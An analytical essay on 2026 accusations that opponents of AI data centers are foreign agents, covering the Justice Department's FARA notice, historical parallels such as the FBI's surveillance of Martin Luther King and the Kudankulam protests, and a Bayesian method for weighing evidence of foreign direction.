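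Two other Republicans, House committee chairs Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, had asked the IRS in April to examine nonprofits with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Ways and Means Committee (2026). They were concerned about election campaigning, which is illegal for charities. In September they made a similar request about data centers, as Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) summarizes what appears to be the same letter, which accuses nonprofits of "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction" and cites OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute. Disinformation is a much vaguer charge than election campaigning, and OpenAI had not accused any American nonprofit of it.

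Smith had already told reporters, "We've tracked down Chinese money", according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. He could have meant money from Neville Roy Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai, or from the Chinese government. No public record shows Chinese government money reaching these groups.

In a September post, Trump wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world, or that data centers are bad for a neighborhood, are "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". In another, which Klippenstein also quotes, he said the government would look for "BAD" and could use the existing criminal and civil justice system to do so. He grouped people who fear an AI catastrophe with people who object to a local data center, although the covert accounts exposed in 2026 give almost no evidence about the first group.

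Some critics also expect more surveillance. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes a campaign to have the government classify AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. Boguslaw's unnamed sources say this would mainly help companies and federal agencies watch critics of AI. This serious charge has little support. One of the campaign's leading advocates, Americans for Responsible Innovation, itself favors stricter rules for AI companies, and there are ordinary reasons to protect systems that banks and airlines depend on.

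### What the Justice Department's notice covers

In a September 16 notice titled "Liability for Unregistered Foreign Agents", the Justice Department reminded citizens and noncitizens that they may have to register or notify the government if they act as agents of a foreign power. It said this applies to "any public activity", including demonstrations meant to further that power's propaganda or other goals. It mentioned a maximum penalty of five years in prison.

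The department named no person or group, announced no charges and did not mention AI or data centers, as Hampton (2026) notes in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*. It affirmed the First Amendment right to express opinions publicly and said it would not base enforcement on beliefs or associations. Everything-PR's *DOJ FARA Warning* (2026), which collects law firms' readings of the notice, adds that neither foreign funding nor agreement with a foreigner is enough to make someone an agent.

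The notice was still unusual, as two national security lawyers said in a podcast episode about it, Aaron and Hickey's *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026). The department warned of agents who "suborn sedition", a phrase lawyers do not normally use about registration. It also invited the public to report undisclosed foreign direction to the FBI, so a supporter of a data center could now report a neighbor who opposes it.

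Klippenstein connects the notice to AI critics because it came two days after Trump's post about traitors. Some other evidence supports this connection. The law firm Cooley linked the notice to demands from Congress for more enforcement, at least two of which concerned AI. A homeland security official had told Klippenstein in 2025 that the government was examining Singham under NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum on domestic political violence. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) quotes the memorandum's instruction to prosecute "all Federal crimes" related to such investigations.

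But other people were equally sure that the notice was about them. The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement (2026) published a letter, *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government*, that called the notice an attempt to suppress protests against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The timing fits that explanation too. Klippenstein also overstates the notice's scope by writing that it applies to anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals. The department wrote about people who do so as the power's agents, and without that condition almost any protester could be breaking the law.

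So Klippenstein's inference is plausible but unproven. A notice that mentions demonstrations and prison together may still frighten a protester without a lawyer, whichever protests it was meant to cover.

### Kevin O'Leary's "irrefutable" evidence

The clearest case in 2026 of sincere critics being called foreign agents was in Box Elder County, Utah, where hundreds of people protested against the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data center development. Kevin O'Leary, its lead investor, called the organizers "proxies for the Chinese government" on social media and Fox News. Richards reports that O'Leary described his evidence as "irrefutable".

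O'Leary's claim was about direction, the hardest of the six questions to answer. To support it, he would have needed something like records of a payment from a Chinese agency together with a request to oppose the project. He produced no such records, and the nonprofit's revenue had barely changed in a decade, which made a large secret payment less likely. He later said he had "no evidence". Two groups he had named sued him and Fox for defamation, according to Hampton.

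His admission is not enough to decide the lawsuit. American law generally requires private people who sue for defamation to show that the speaker was at least careless. Public figures must show that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a group that campaigns publicly on an issue may count as a public figure in disputes about it. Someone can believe a claim without having evidence for it, but O'Leary had also told viewers that he had proof, and he was in a position to know whether he did.

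The Supreme Court set out the rule for private people in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, had falsely called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist" and linked him to a communist campaign against the police. After a second trial, a jury awarded him $400,000 in 1981, about 12 years after the article. A lawsuit is therefore a slow remedy for someone whose county board votes next month.

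*Data Center Gaslighting* (Dragu, 2026), published in the John Birch Society's current magazine, took the other side. It mocked the idea that people who oppose a data center in their neighborhood are serving foreign actors and leftist billionaires. Gallup found that 63 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their area, so the accusation now covers many people who would normally be quick to believe it about others.

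### The FBI and Martin Luther King

Reagan's accusation against the nuclear freeze movement did limited damage, partly because the FBI contradicted it. But the FBI itself had made a similar accusation against the civil rights movement.

The FBI had a real reason to start investigating. Stanley Levison, a New York businessman and lawyer, was one of Martin Luther King's closest advisers. FBI informants inside the American Communist Party had reported that Levison helped manage the party's secret finances in the early 1950s. The historian David Garrow, who is very critical of the bureau, concluded in *The FBI and Martin Luther King, Jr.* (1981) that these reports were substantially true. The party also had a motive to try to influence King, because it took Soviet money and wanted influence over Black Americans.

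The FBI did not find that Levison was using King to carry out the party's plans. In 1962 it began wiretapping Levison with Attorney General Robert Kennedy's approval. In June 1963 President Kennedy personally urged King to break with Levison and with Jack O'Dell, an employee who had also been close to the party. King asked for proof. O'Dell had to leave his job, and for a time King communicated with Levison through an intermediary.

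That August, the bureau's analysts told its director, J. Edgar Hoover, that communists had largely failed to gain influence over Black Americans. Hoover rejected the report with scorn. A week later, after the March on Washington, the head of the analysts' division described King as "the most dangerous Negro of the future" from the standpoint of communism and national security. The division reversed its position because the analysts had learned which answer Hoover wanted, not because of new evidence of communist control.

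In October, Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King as well. The bureau used its surveillance to collect details of King's private life. In late 1964 it sent him a tape recording and an anonymous letter that appeared to urge him to kill himself. A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated this in 1975 and 1976. The FBI told the committee that it had never had evidence that King himself was a communist, and the committee saw no evidence that his two advisers had exploited the movement for the party.

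Levison's past was a fair reason to ask what he was doing in the 1960s. The FBI continued its surveillance even after evidence from years of wiretaps had settled that question in King's favor.

### The Kudankulam protests

India's government made a similar accusation in a dispute about the risks of Kudankulam, a nuclear power plant with Russian-designed reactors near the country's southern tip. Local people had opposed the plant since the 1980s, and the protests grew much larger in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Many protesters came from fishing villages and feared for their safety and their catch.

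In February 2012, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told the journal *Science* that nongovernmental organizations, "mostly I think based in the United States", had caused difficulties for the nuclear program. The government took away several organizations' permission to receive foreign money and deported a German visitor it accused of helping the protesters. S. P. Udayakumar, the movement's best-known leader, denied taking foreign money and demanded an apology from Singh.

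Some Indian charities near the plant did receive foreign donations, but the government never publicly showed that foreign donors had started or directed the protests. The suspected motive was also weak. An American company that wanted to sell reactors to India might welcome trouble for a Russian competitor, but Indian anti-nuclear campaigners also opposed a French project at Jaitapur and American reactors planned elsewhere.

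The police brought sedition cases against thousands of villagers. In May 2013 India's Supreme Court allowed the plant to open but imposed safety conditions and told the authorities to try to withdraw the criminal cases. The accusation still spread. In a report leaked in 2014, India's domestic intelligence service claimed that foreign-funded groups had cut economic growth by two to three percentage points a year, which is very hard to believe. The government suspended Greenpeace India's permission to receive foreign money the following year.

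Some of the protesters' concerns had a basis. Critics had questioned the quality of parts from a Russian supplier after the Russian authorities arrested one of its managers. In April 2013 the Indian regulator announced that tests had found four defective valves. It found them before the plant started up, and there has been no disaster at Kudankulam since. Whether the protesters received foreign donations had no bearing on whether the valves were defective.

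### Whether the accusation works

People who accuse protesters of having foreign support presumably expect the accusation to reduce sympathy for them. To test this, researchers could describe a protest to all respondents, tell a randomly chosen half that officials suspect Chinese support, and compare the two groups' sympathy. Each group would need about 1,560 respondents to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent in the share who sympathize. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment about opponents of data centers.

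In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people newspaper headlines about fictitious political candidates. Some headlines asserted that a candidate had ties to something disreputable, and others only asked whether he did. The questions damaged the candidates' image almost as much as the assertions, and even headlines denying the ties did some harm. If the same applies to protesters, a politician who says that China "may be" behind them can hurt them without claiming anything that evidence could refute.

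Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2020) asked Americans to react to an imaginary election in which a foreign country took sides. People condemned the interference more strongly when it helped the other party than when it helped their own. The study was about elections, not protests, but it suggests that an accusation works best on people who already dislike the accused. Opponents of data centers belong to both parties, so accusations that rely on partisan dislike should work less well against them.

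Polls fit that guess. In Heatmap's surveys, opposition to a nearby data center rose slightly between May 2026, when Burgum made his remark about foreign money, and August, so the accusations evidently did not reverse public opposition. Opposition might still have risen faster without them, and people can dislike a data center and also distrust the group that organizes against it.

### What false accusations cost

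People who stay silent because of an accusation are hard to count because they leave no record. The groups that publicly denounced the Justice Department's notice were not silenced by it. A retired teacher considering whether to speak at a planning meeting is more likely to be deterred, and nobody will report it if she stays silent. In past cases, the effect has been large when officials acted on their accusations. O'Dell lost his job, and Indian villagers spent years under the threat of sedition charges.

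The evidence about scientists is better. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to China. Several of those prosecutions failed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65 percent worried about collaborating with China. Worried scientists may have been more willing to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The program concerned research money and secrets rather than political influence, but someone deciding whether to join a panel with Xue Lan would have similar fears.

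Lost contact between American and Chinese scientists matters for AI safety because some proposed solutions need both countries to take part. American scientists who stop talking to Chinese ones lose the chance to persuade them, and Chinese safety researchers are among the people most likely to argue for caution in Beijing.

An accusation can also distract officials from the warning itself. A data center's effect on a county's electricity bills depends on its power contract, and whether an advanced AI system can escape human control depends on the system, no matter who raises the concern. If officials discuss only who is speaking, they are likely to miss correct warnings.

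### What a missed operation costs

Foreign states do secretly pay Americans, and officials who said nothing for fear of offending sincere people would let the payments continue. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly giving nearly $10 million to an American company that made political videos. The Justice Department said the company's more than 2,000 videos drew over 16 million views on YouTube alone. Prosecutors said the company's founders hid the source of the money from their own commentators, so the commentators needed a warning as much as their viewers did.

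Other cases involve people with direct access to power. On May 1, 2026, a federal jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera of conspiracy and of failing to register as a foreign agent for Venezuela's government, his secret client, FARA.us reports. Prosecutors have also accused Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, of acting at the request of Chinese officials in exchange for millions of dollars. Her first trial ended without a verdict in late 2025. A researcher who studied only social media would have missed both cases.

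Sincere critics can still be acting under foreign direction. On August 5, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of four American activists, including Omali Yeshitela of the African People's Socialist Party, for conspiring to act as agents of Russia. Prosecutors said a Moscow organizer who worked with Russian intelligence had funded and guided some of their activities. The jury had acquitted defendants of actually being unregistered agents. That can be legally consistent with the conspiracy convictions, because a conspiracy is an agreement and can exist even if nobody carries it out, but The Militant's *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026) calls the verdict contradictory.

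Yeshitela had led his party since the 1970s, long before the contact with Moscow, so his politics were plainly his own. The Nation's *The DOJ Is Using “Foreign Agents” Accusations to Repress Black Liberation Organizers* places the case in a long history of using such charges against the left. That history is real and is a reason to examine the evidence of Russian instructions closely, but it doesn't make the instructions harmless. The four received probation and community service.

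Canada has made both errors within a few years. Before the 2021 election, Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament, proposed a register of foreign agents, and false stories in Chinese-language media claimed it would threaten Chinese Canadians. A panel of senior civil servants could have warned the public but did not, and Chiu lost his seat. Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led a public inquiry, later found a reasonable possibility that the stories had affected the result in his district, though she could not be certain.

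In 2024 a committee of Canadian parliamentarians reported that some of their colleagues were "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign interference. It published no names, so every member came under suspicion. Hogue examined the intelligence and in January 2025 reported finding no evidence that members had conspired with foreign states against Canada. She wrote that some had behaved questionably, but that the committee's wording was stronger than the intelligence justified.

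American officials now have fewer ways to give a careful warning, because in 2025 the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force closed and Attorney General Bondi limited criminal FARA cases. King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* notes that Bondi's order, read literally, could rule out criminal cases over operations that send information into the United States rather than take it out. An administration worried about covert Chinese influence on data centers would want investigators for those operations.

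### Reducing both errors

How sure an official should be depends on what the official is about to do. Let F be the harm of accusing sincere people and M the harm of staying silent about a real operation. If p is the probability that the operation is real, speaking out causes less expected harm when

p > F/(F + M)

Suppose falsely accusing a named group in public would do four times as much harm as staying silent about a real operation. An official should then be at least 80 percent sure before making the accusation. A confidential inquiry does much less harm to innocent people. If that harm were only a quarter of the harm of missing a real operation, 20 percent would be enough. Fairly weak evidence was therefore enough to justify the House committee's request for a briefing, but not O'Leary's accusation on national television.

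The Justice Department once had a similar written standard. Under a policy it adopted in 2018, it would publicly identify a foreign influence operation only if it could attribute the activity to a foreign government with high confidence. The policy also barred disclosure for partisan reasons. Reporters could ask officials whether a new accusation meets that standard.

Investigators can also speak to the targets before they speak to the public. If the FBI learns that a Chinese official has approached an environmental group, it can treat the group as a potential victim and share what it knows. King got a warning without proof, so he could not judge it. A group that receives specific facts can refuse the money or cut off the contact, and investigators will learn something from its response.

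Groups can make false accusations harder by publishing their large donors and any conditions on the money. They should be able to keep the names of small donors and members private. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organization, because its members had faced threats and lost jobs. A disclosure rule that covers foreign governments, foreign foundations and gifts above a fairly high amount would settle most questions about who controls a group without exposing people who gave $20. It should also apply to the AI industry's political groups.

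The registration law would work better with narrower wording. ICNL (2025) told the Justice Department that the department had once made a Pennsylvania church register because the church printed signs for a rally at the "request" of European visitors. A law that broad gives ordinary groups reason to fear any foreign contact. Everything-PR reports that the department plans new rules that may widen the exemptions companies and law firms use. The department could do the same for churches and charities. In the meantime, a group that is unsure whether it must register can ask the department for an opinion in advance. The department has released 199 of these opinions, according to FARA.us.

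Companies that expose fake accounts should publish the account names, sample posts and their reasons for the attribution, so that other people can check them.

Accusers can do the most good by claiming no more than they can support. The public evidence justifies only much weaker versions of the best-known statements from 2026.

| Statement | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| House committee leaders: a "coordinated effort" by China and others | Chinese state media criticized American data centers, and a Chinese company's staff probably ran fake accounts that few people noticed |
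| Representative Smith: "We've tracked down Chinese money" | An American in Shanghai funds nonprofits whose leaders overlap with those of a party that campaigns against data centers |
| President Trump: a "SICK conspiracy" that pleases only China | China would probably benefit if the United States built fewer data centers |
| Kevin O'Leary: "proxies for the Chinese government" | Nothing, by his own account |

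The public still learns something useful from the weaker versions. They are also easier to correct, because each describes a particular act by a particular person or organization, and new evidence could show that it did not happen.

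## Weighing the evidence in a single case

An official who wants to be 80 percent sure before accusing a group needs a way to estimate how likely the accusation is to be true. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much each piece of evidence should raise or lower that estimate. The data center examples below use invented groups, accounts and numbers.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

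The simplest version of the rule uses odds. If foreign states direct 1 protest group in 100, the odds that they direct a randomly chosen group are 1 to 99. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b).

A likelihood ratio says how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The CIA once sponsored tests of this method. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick, one of the analysts who took part, gives the example of a country that moves troops to its border. If such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

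People often consider only one of the two probabilities in the ratio. *Legal Probabilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) describes a prosecutor who says that only 3 percent of children who have not been abused rock back and forth. That makes rocking sound like strong evidence of abuse, but if 3 percent of abused children also rock, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

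### A group accused of taking orders

Suppose a group called Mill County Residents opposes a data center, and the developer claims the group acts on a foreign state's instructions. An investigator initially gives the claim a 1 percent chance of being true, then finds three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
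|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The group's messages match the state's media | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 99 | 1.5% |
| The group has a foreign donor | 40% | 20% | 2 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| A state body sent the group a verified instruction | 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 300 to 99 | 75% |

The matching messages are weak evidence because the state's media copy American reporting, so a group that repeats what the local newspaper says about power bills will sound like the state's media. The foreign donor also adds little, since many groups have foreign donors who never tell them what to do.

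The instruction is much stronger evidence because it would hardly ever turn up in groups that don't take orders, even though an investigator would find one in only a fifth of the groups that do. It still isn't proof, because an official may write to a group that ignores him, or a forger may fool the people who checked the message.

Counting groups gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 groups, 1,000 would take foreign orders, and 72 of those would show all three pieces of evidence. About 24 of the other 99,000 would also show all three. An investigator who accused all 96 would be right in three quarters of the cases.

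Innocent groups far outnumber guilty ones, so even if only 0.2 percent of innocent groups would have such an instruction, a group that has one can be much less than 99.8 percent likely to be guilty. Lawyers call ignoring this difference in numbers the prosecutor's fallacy. The foreign donor doubles the odds of guilt, though they were very low to begin with, so it would be the opposite mistake to call the donor worthless as evidence because plenty of innocent groups have one.

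The rule also shows how much a failed search should lower the probability. If the investigator had looked for an instruction and found none, the probability would have fallen only from 2.9 to 2.4 percent, because the same search would have found nothing in most groups that take orders. If a grand jury with access to emails and bank records would find an instruction in 80 percent of such groups, then finding none would lower the probability from 2.9 to 0.6 percent.

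### Which numbers matter

| Change to the example | Probability before the instruction | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.9% | 75% |
| Start at 0.1% | 0.3% | 23% |
| Start at 10% | 25% | 97% |
| Ratio of 3 for the messages | 5.7% | 86% |
| Ratio of 1 for the donor | 1.5% | 60% |
| Ratio of 10 for the instruction | 2.9% | 23% |
| Ratio of 1,000 for the instruction | 2.9% | 97% |

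The starting figure and the instruction matter most. Two people who argue about the donor are therefore probably arguing about the wrong thing.

The starting figure is also the hardest to justify, because nobody knows what share of local groups take foreign orders. One solution is to try a range of figures, including those most favorable to the accused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for a Minnesota paternity case in which a genetic match had a ratio of 1,121. Any starting figure above about 0.8 percent made the man more than 90 percent likely to be the father, so the court did not need to choose an exact one. The case against Mill County Residents is less robust, because it reaches 80 percent only if the investigator starts at 1.3 percent or more.

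Critics of the CIA's tests objected that analysts would never agree on the ratios. Supporters replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to see. Both sides have a point, and a sensible compromise is to calculate the ratios without reporting them too precisely. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, tells experts with limited data to give only a rough range, such as 10 to 100 times. Experts who rely on experience alone should use words and admit that others may disagree.

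### A cluster of accounts

The origin of accounts is often easier to judge than the origin of groups. Suppose that 40 accounts pose as Mill County householders and link to five websites, and an investigator suspects that a certain foreign company runs them all. She again starts at 1 percent. The websites send their visitor statistics to the same Google Analytics account as the company's own site, and this evidence has a ratio of 200. The websites were also registered in the same week as several of the company's other sites, which adds evidence with a ratio of 10. The odds are now 2,000 to 99, a probability of about 95 percent.

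After the EU banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used this method to search for replacement sites. Smith and colleagues report that the analysts counted a site only if it matched on at least two technical indicators. One match can easily be a coincidence. For example, a different Russian site that Smith and colleagues examined shared its internet address with about 1,700 others.

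However, the shared statistics account would exist whether the posts had persuaded the whole county or nobody. Its likelihood ratio on the question of effect is therefore 1, and the investigator has learned nothing about effect. She also hasn't learned whether Mill County Residents takes orders, even if the fake householders reposted its flyers.

Forensic scientists have a similar problem with DNA. A match can show whose blood was on the floor, but not how it got there or whether anyone committed a crime. The Forensic Science Regulator suggests that experts state which of these questions their findings do not address. A company that exposes fake accounts could likewise state when its findings do not address who directed the accounts or what effect they had.

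### Reports that cite one another

Multiplying ratios works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. In 1964 the Los Angeles police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins for robbery because they matched witnesses' descriptions. At their trial a mathematician multiplied the chances of a beard, a mustache, a blond woman, a ponytail and so on, and got a 1 in 12 million chance that a couple would have all of these traits. But men with beards often have mustaches too, so the real chance was higher. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly for this reason.

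Readers can easily make the same mistake with news reports. Suppose a newspaper quotes an unnamed official who says that Mill County Residents takes foreign orders. A think tank cites the newspaper, and a senator cites the think tank. If a reader gives each of the three statements a likelihood ratio of 5 and multiplies them, the probability rises from 1 to 56 percent. But all three rest on one official's claim, so the ratio should be counted only once, which gives about 5 percent. Before the Iraq war, some of the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger traced back to one set of forged documents.

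A reader should therefore trace each report to its original evidence and count that evidence once. The 2026 disclosures by OpenAI, X and Alethea, for example, overlap. A later report deserves extra weight only if it adds new evidence or checks the original. For the 2020 US election, the Atlantic Council's research lab built a public tracker that rated allegations of foreign interference on their evidence, credibility, bias and transparency. A similar tracker for allegations of foreign influence on AI debates would save readers much of this work.

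Dependence can also be less obvious. Zlotnick points out that an analyst may learn almost nothing from troop movements late in a crisis, because the analyst already knows that the larger country is at least trying to frighten its neighbor, and it would move troops for that purpose too. Similarly, if the leader of Mill County Residents openly admires the foreign government, he would probably repeat its media with or without orders. The matching messages would then have a ratio close to 1.

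### Planted and selected evidence

Someone who wants to discredit a group may forge evidence against it. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014) gives the ease of planting false evidence as one reason attribution is difficult. *Attributing Endless Mayfly*, a case study of a covert online operation, recommends using several indicators, partly because of false flags.

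If evidence can be forged, it is more likely to turn up against innocent groups, which lowers the ratio. In the example, an innocent group had a 0.2 percent chance of a verified instruction turning up against it. If that chance were 2 percent because opponents often plant convincing emails, the ratio would fall from 100 to about 10, and the probability from 75 to 23 percent.

Evidence is stronger when it is hard to fake. Anyone can give an account a Russian name, as happened in the Alabama Senate race. Planting the same email on both a ministry's server and an American's phone is much harder.

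An investigator's opinions can also bias how they weigh the evidence. In 1962 Cuban refugees said they had seen objects that looked like missiles near Havana. Zlotnick observes that analysts who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish were inclined to doubt them. In the same way, someone who is sure that a foreign state is behind a protest will be inclined to accept a forged email as genuine. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends keeping irrelevant information from experts, so the person who tests the email should not know which group it incriminates.

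Genuine evidence can also mislead if an accuser chooses which parts to show. Suppose that Mill County Residents published 400 posts in a year, and that one in 40 posts by any group of this kind resembles something in the foreign state's media. An accuser could then find about ten such posts even if the group were innocent. Shown together, ten matching posts look incriminating, but their likelihood ratio is close to 1 if the accuser picked them out of 400. Readers should ask how many posts the accuser looked at.

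What an accuser leaves out may also be informative. If a developer has all of a group's emails and publishes only those about a foreign donor, and none of these shows the donor giving instructions, the unpublished emails probably don't either.

### When to accuse

Whether 75 percent is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The threshold is the harm from a false accusation divided by the combined harm from a false accusation and a missed operation. If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a missed operation, the threshold is 80 percent. Legal scholars use the same reasoning for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should be at least 90 percent sure before it convicts. Günther (2026) argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that judges should decide cases by minimizing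 expected harm.

At 75 percent, an official should not publicly accuse Mill County Residents, but has more than enough reason to open a confidential inquiry. One more independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 would raise the probability to just over 80 percent. A record of payment from the state body would probably be much stronger evidence.

Deciding by probability alone faces a well-known objection. Imagine that 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell who stood aside. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict one on that basis. Likewise, if foreign states directed 85 percent of the groups that one donor supports, deciding by probability alone would allow an official to accuse them all without looking at what any had done. Officials should therefore also require some evidence about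 the group's own conduct, such as an instruction it received and followed.

### The same finding, written badly and well

Here is how a careless investigator might report the case:

> Mill County Residents is a foreign front. It repeats state propaganda, takes foreign money and follows orders from abroad, as leaked emails prove. Multiple reports confirm that foreign interference is killing the county's data center.

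A careful one might write:

> We think it is likely (roughly 75 percent) that the leader of Mill County Residents acted on an instruction from a foreign state's information office. Our main evidence is one email, which we found on both the sender's server and the recipient's phone. The foreign donation and the resemblance to state media add little support. We found no payment from the state and no sign that other members knew of the email. We did not examine whether the campaign affected the county's decision. If the email turned out to be forged, we would withdraw this judgment.

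The careless version bases a claim about the whole group on one email to one person, and adds a claim about effect that nobody investigated. In the careful version, the investigators write "we found no payment" because they can't know that there was no payment. Even the careful version belongs in a confidential briefing, because 75 percent is below the threshold for a public accusation.

### A checklist

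| Question | What to ask | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | What would the state gain, and what would it lose if someone exposed it? | The state is pleased |
| Activity | Who did what, and when? Did the accuser show everything or a selection? | Talk of a "campaign" with no examples |
| Origin | Which independent indicators point to an operator, and how easily could someone fake them? | The posts sound like state media |
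| Direction | Did the state give an instruction, and did the group act on it? | A foreign donor, a meeting or a shared opinion |
| Reach | How many real people outside the operation saw the messages or passed them on? | The number of accounts or posts |
| Effect | What changed that would not have changed anyway? | A vote or a moratorium came afterward |

Before drawing a conclusion:

- For each piece of evidence, estimate how likely it would be if the claim were false.
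- Trace every report to its original evidence, and count that evidence once.
- Try a lower starting figure and see whether the conclusion survives.
- Compare the result with the cost of being wrong.
- Claim only what the evidence answers among the six questions.
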